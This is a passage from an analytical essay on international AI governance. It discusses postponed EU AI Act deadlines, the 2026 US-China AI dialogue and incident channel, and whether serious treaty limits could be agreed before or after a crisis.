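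Both explanations are probably partly right, and together they are a warning for an AI treaty. Lawmakers set the duties before the tools existed, as governments would in an early agreement, and postponed the duties when the tools were late. If a treaty let inspections begin only when monitoring devices were ready, a government that disliked inspections would have a reason to delay the devices.

The Commission originally proposed something similar. The duties would have started soon after the standards were ready, with the new dates serving only as a final deadline. The European Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates give companies more certainty and remove any reward for delaying the standards, although lawmakers could postpone the dates again.

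A treaty would be harder to loosen than the AI Act, because rivals would have to agree to the change. But governments under pressure from the same industry might all want looser terms. Letting the parties tighten limits quickly but relax them only through a slower procedure would give some protection, though limits that turned out to be too strict would also last longer.

### The US–China dialogue

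The US-China talks are the closest current example of a narrow first step. In May 2026, the two governments agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). In September they added a standing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue was for exchanging views on risks and benefits (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two sides also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

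An incident channel is useful even between governments that distrust each other. If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power network, Beijing might take it for an attack, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. Neither side gives up much by joining, so the channel is unlikely to collapse early.

The channel could still fail when the governments need it. Berkowitz noted in September that nobody had made clear which incidents were serious enough to report. By mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government might also stay silent about an accident if reporting it would reveal a secret project.

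The White House had promised another exchange by November, which The Korea Times took to be the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. That meeting produced little detail. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

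The pledge on military AI is similarly loose. In AsiaOne's report, Bessent first applied it to "any military decisions" and then to "major" military actions. The difference could determine whether a ship's defences may fire at incoming missiles without human approval. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither the pledge nor the guardrails. Its only reference to AI is Xi's general call for coordination on safety and for human control. Neither Bessent nor Xinhua described a separate session of the new dialogue.

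Supporters see the talks as a foundation. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before an emergency makes it necessary. Former American officials told Chow that the talks also help Washington learn about China's progress and weaknesses. That benefit may win the talks support in Washington, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to say less.

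A less hopeful reading is that the talks substitute for limits. Trump agreed to the alert system in September but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said afterwards that American laboratories had to stay ahead. The dialogue has not slowed the competition, and governments could point to it when critics ask what they are doing about the danger.

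In the worked example, even a little false assurance of this kind cancelled the benefit of a narrow agreement. The next few meetings should show which reading is more accurate. If the two governments define a reportable incident, test the channel in a drill and begin joint work on evaluating models, they will have a basis for further cooperation. Another general statement would suggest that they don't want to go beyond the channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

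### Whether a serious agreement is on offer

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, objects that no serious early agreement is on offer. If he is right, governments are not choosing between signing now and waiting, and arguments about treaty design are premature. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, has suggested that a crisis may have to come before a serious agreement.

Recent events support the objection, at least for strict limits. The September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and the November one added no binding text. Industry opinion is less hostile to limits than these results suggest. Finke cites a discussion at the 2026 World Economic Forum in which the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development, though they too doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

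Scher and colleagues accept that the political will is missing, but argue that measures must be ready for quick adoption when leaders decide to act. The response to the Chernobyl nuclear accident is an encouraging precedent. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September governments had adopted a convention requiring states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. They moved this quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting such accidents the year before.

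However, the Chernobyl convention required only notification, which is roughly what the United States and China have already agreed to for AI. A crisis may speed up a thin agreement without speeding up a strict one. Verification equipment also takes years to build, so governments that began work on it only after a disaster could sign strict limits at once but would have no good way to check compliance.

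Waiting for a crisis is also dangerous. The first serious accident might be irreversible, or each government might blame the other for it. Frightened leaders might also adopt whatever draft was at hand, even one with bad terms that would be hard to remove. In Tan's model, a limited disaster would not by itself slow the race.

The effort of preparing is small compared with these risks, and much of the work needs no treaty. Finke suggests surveying AI experts in the United States and China about which dangers they take seriously and what evidence would show that development could safely continue. He expects the answers to conflict at first, but they might reveal unexpected agreement. He also asks AI companies to turn the conditions they now set for releasing a model into conditions a treaty could use. Meanwhile, governments could test monitoring equipment and draft several agreements of different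 strengths, since they cannot know how much their rivals would accept in a crisis.
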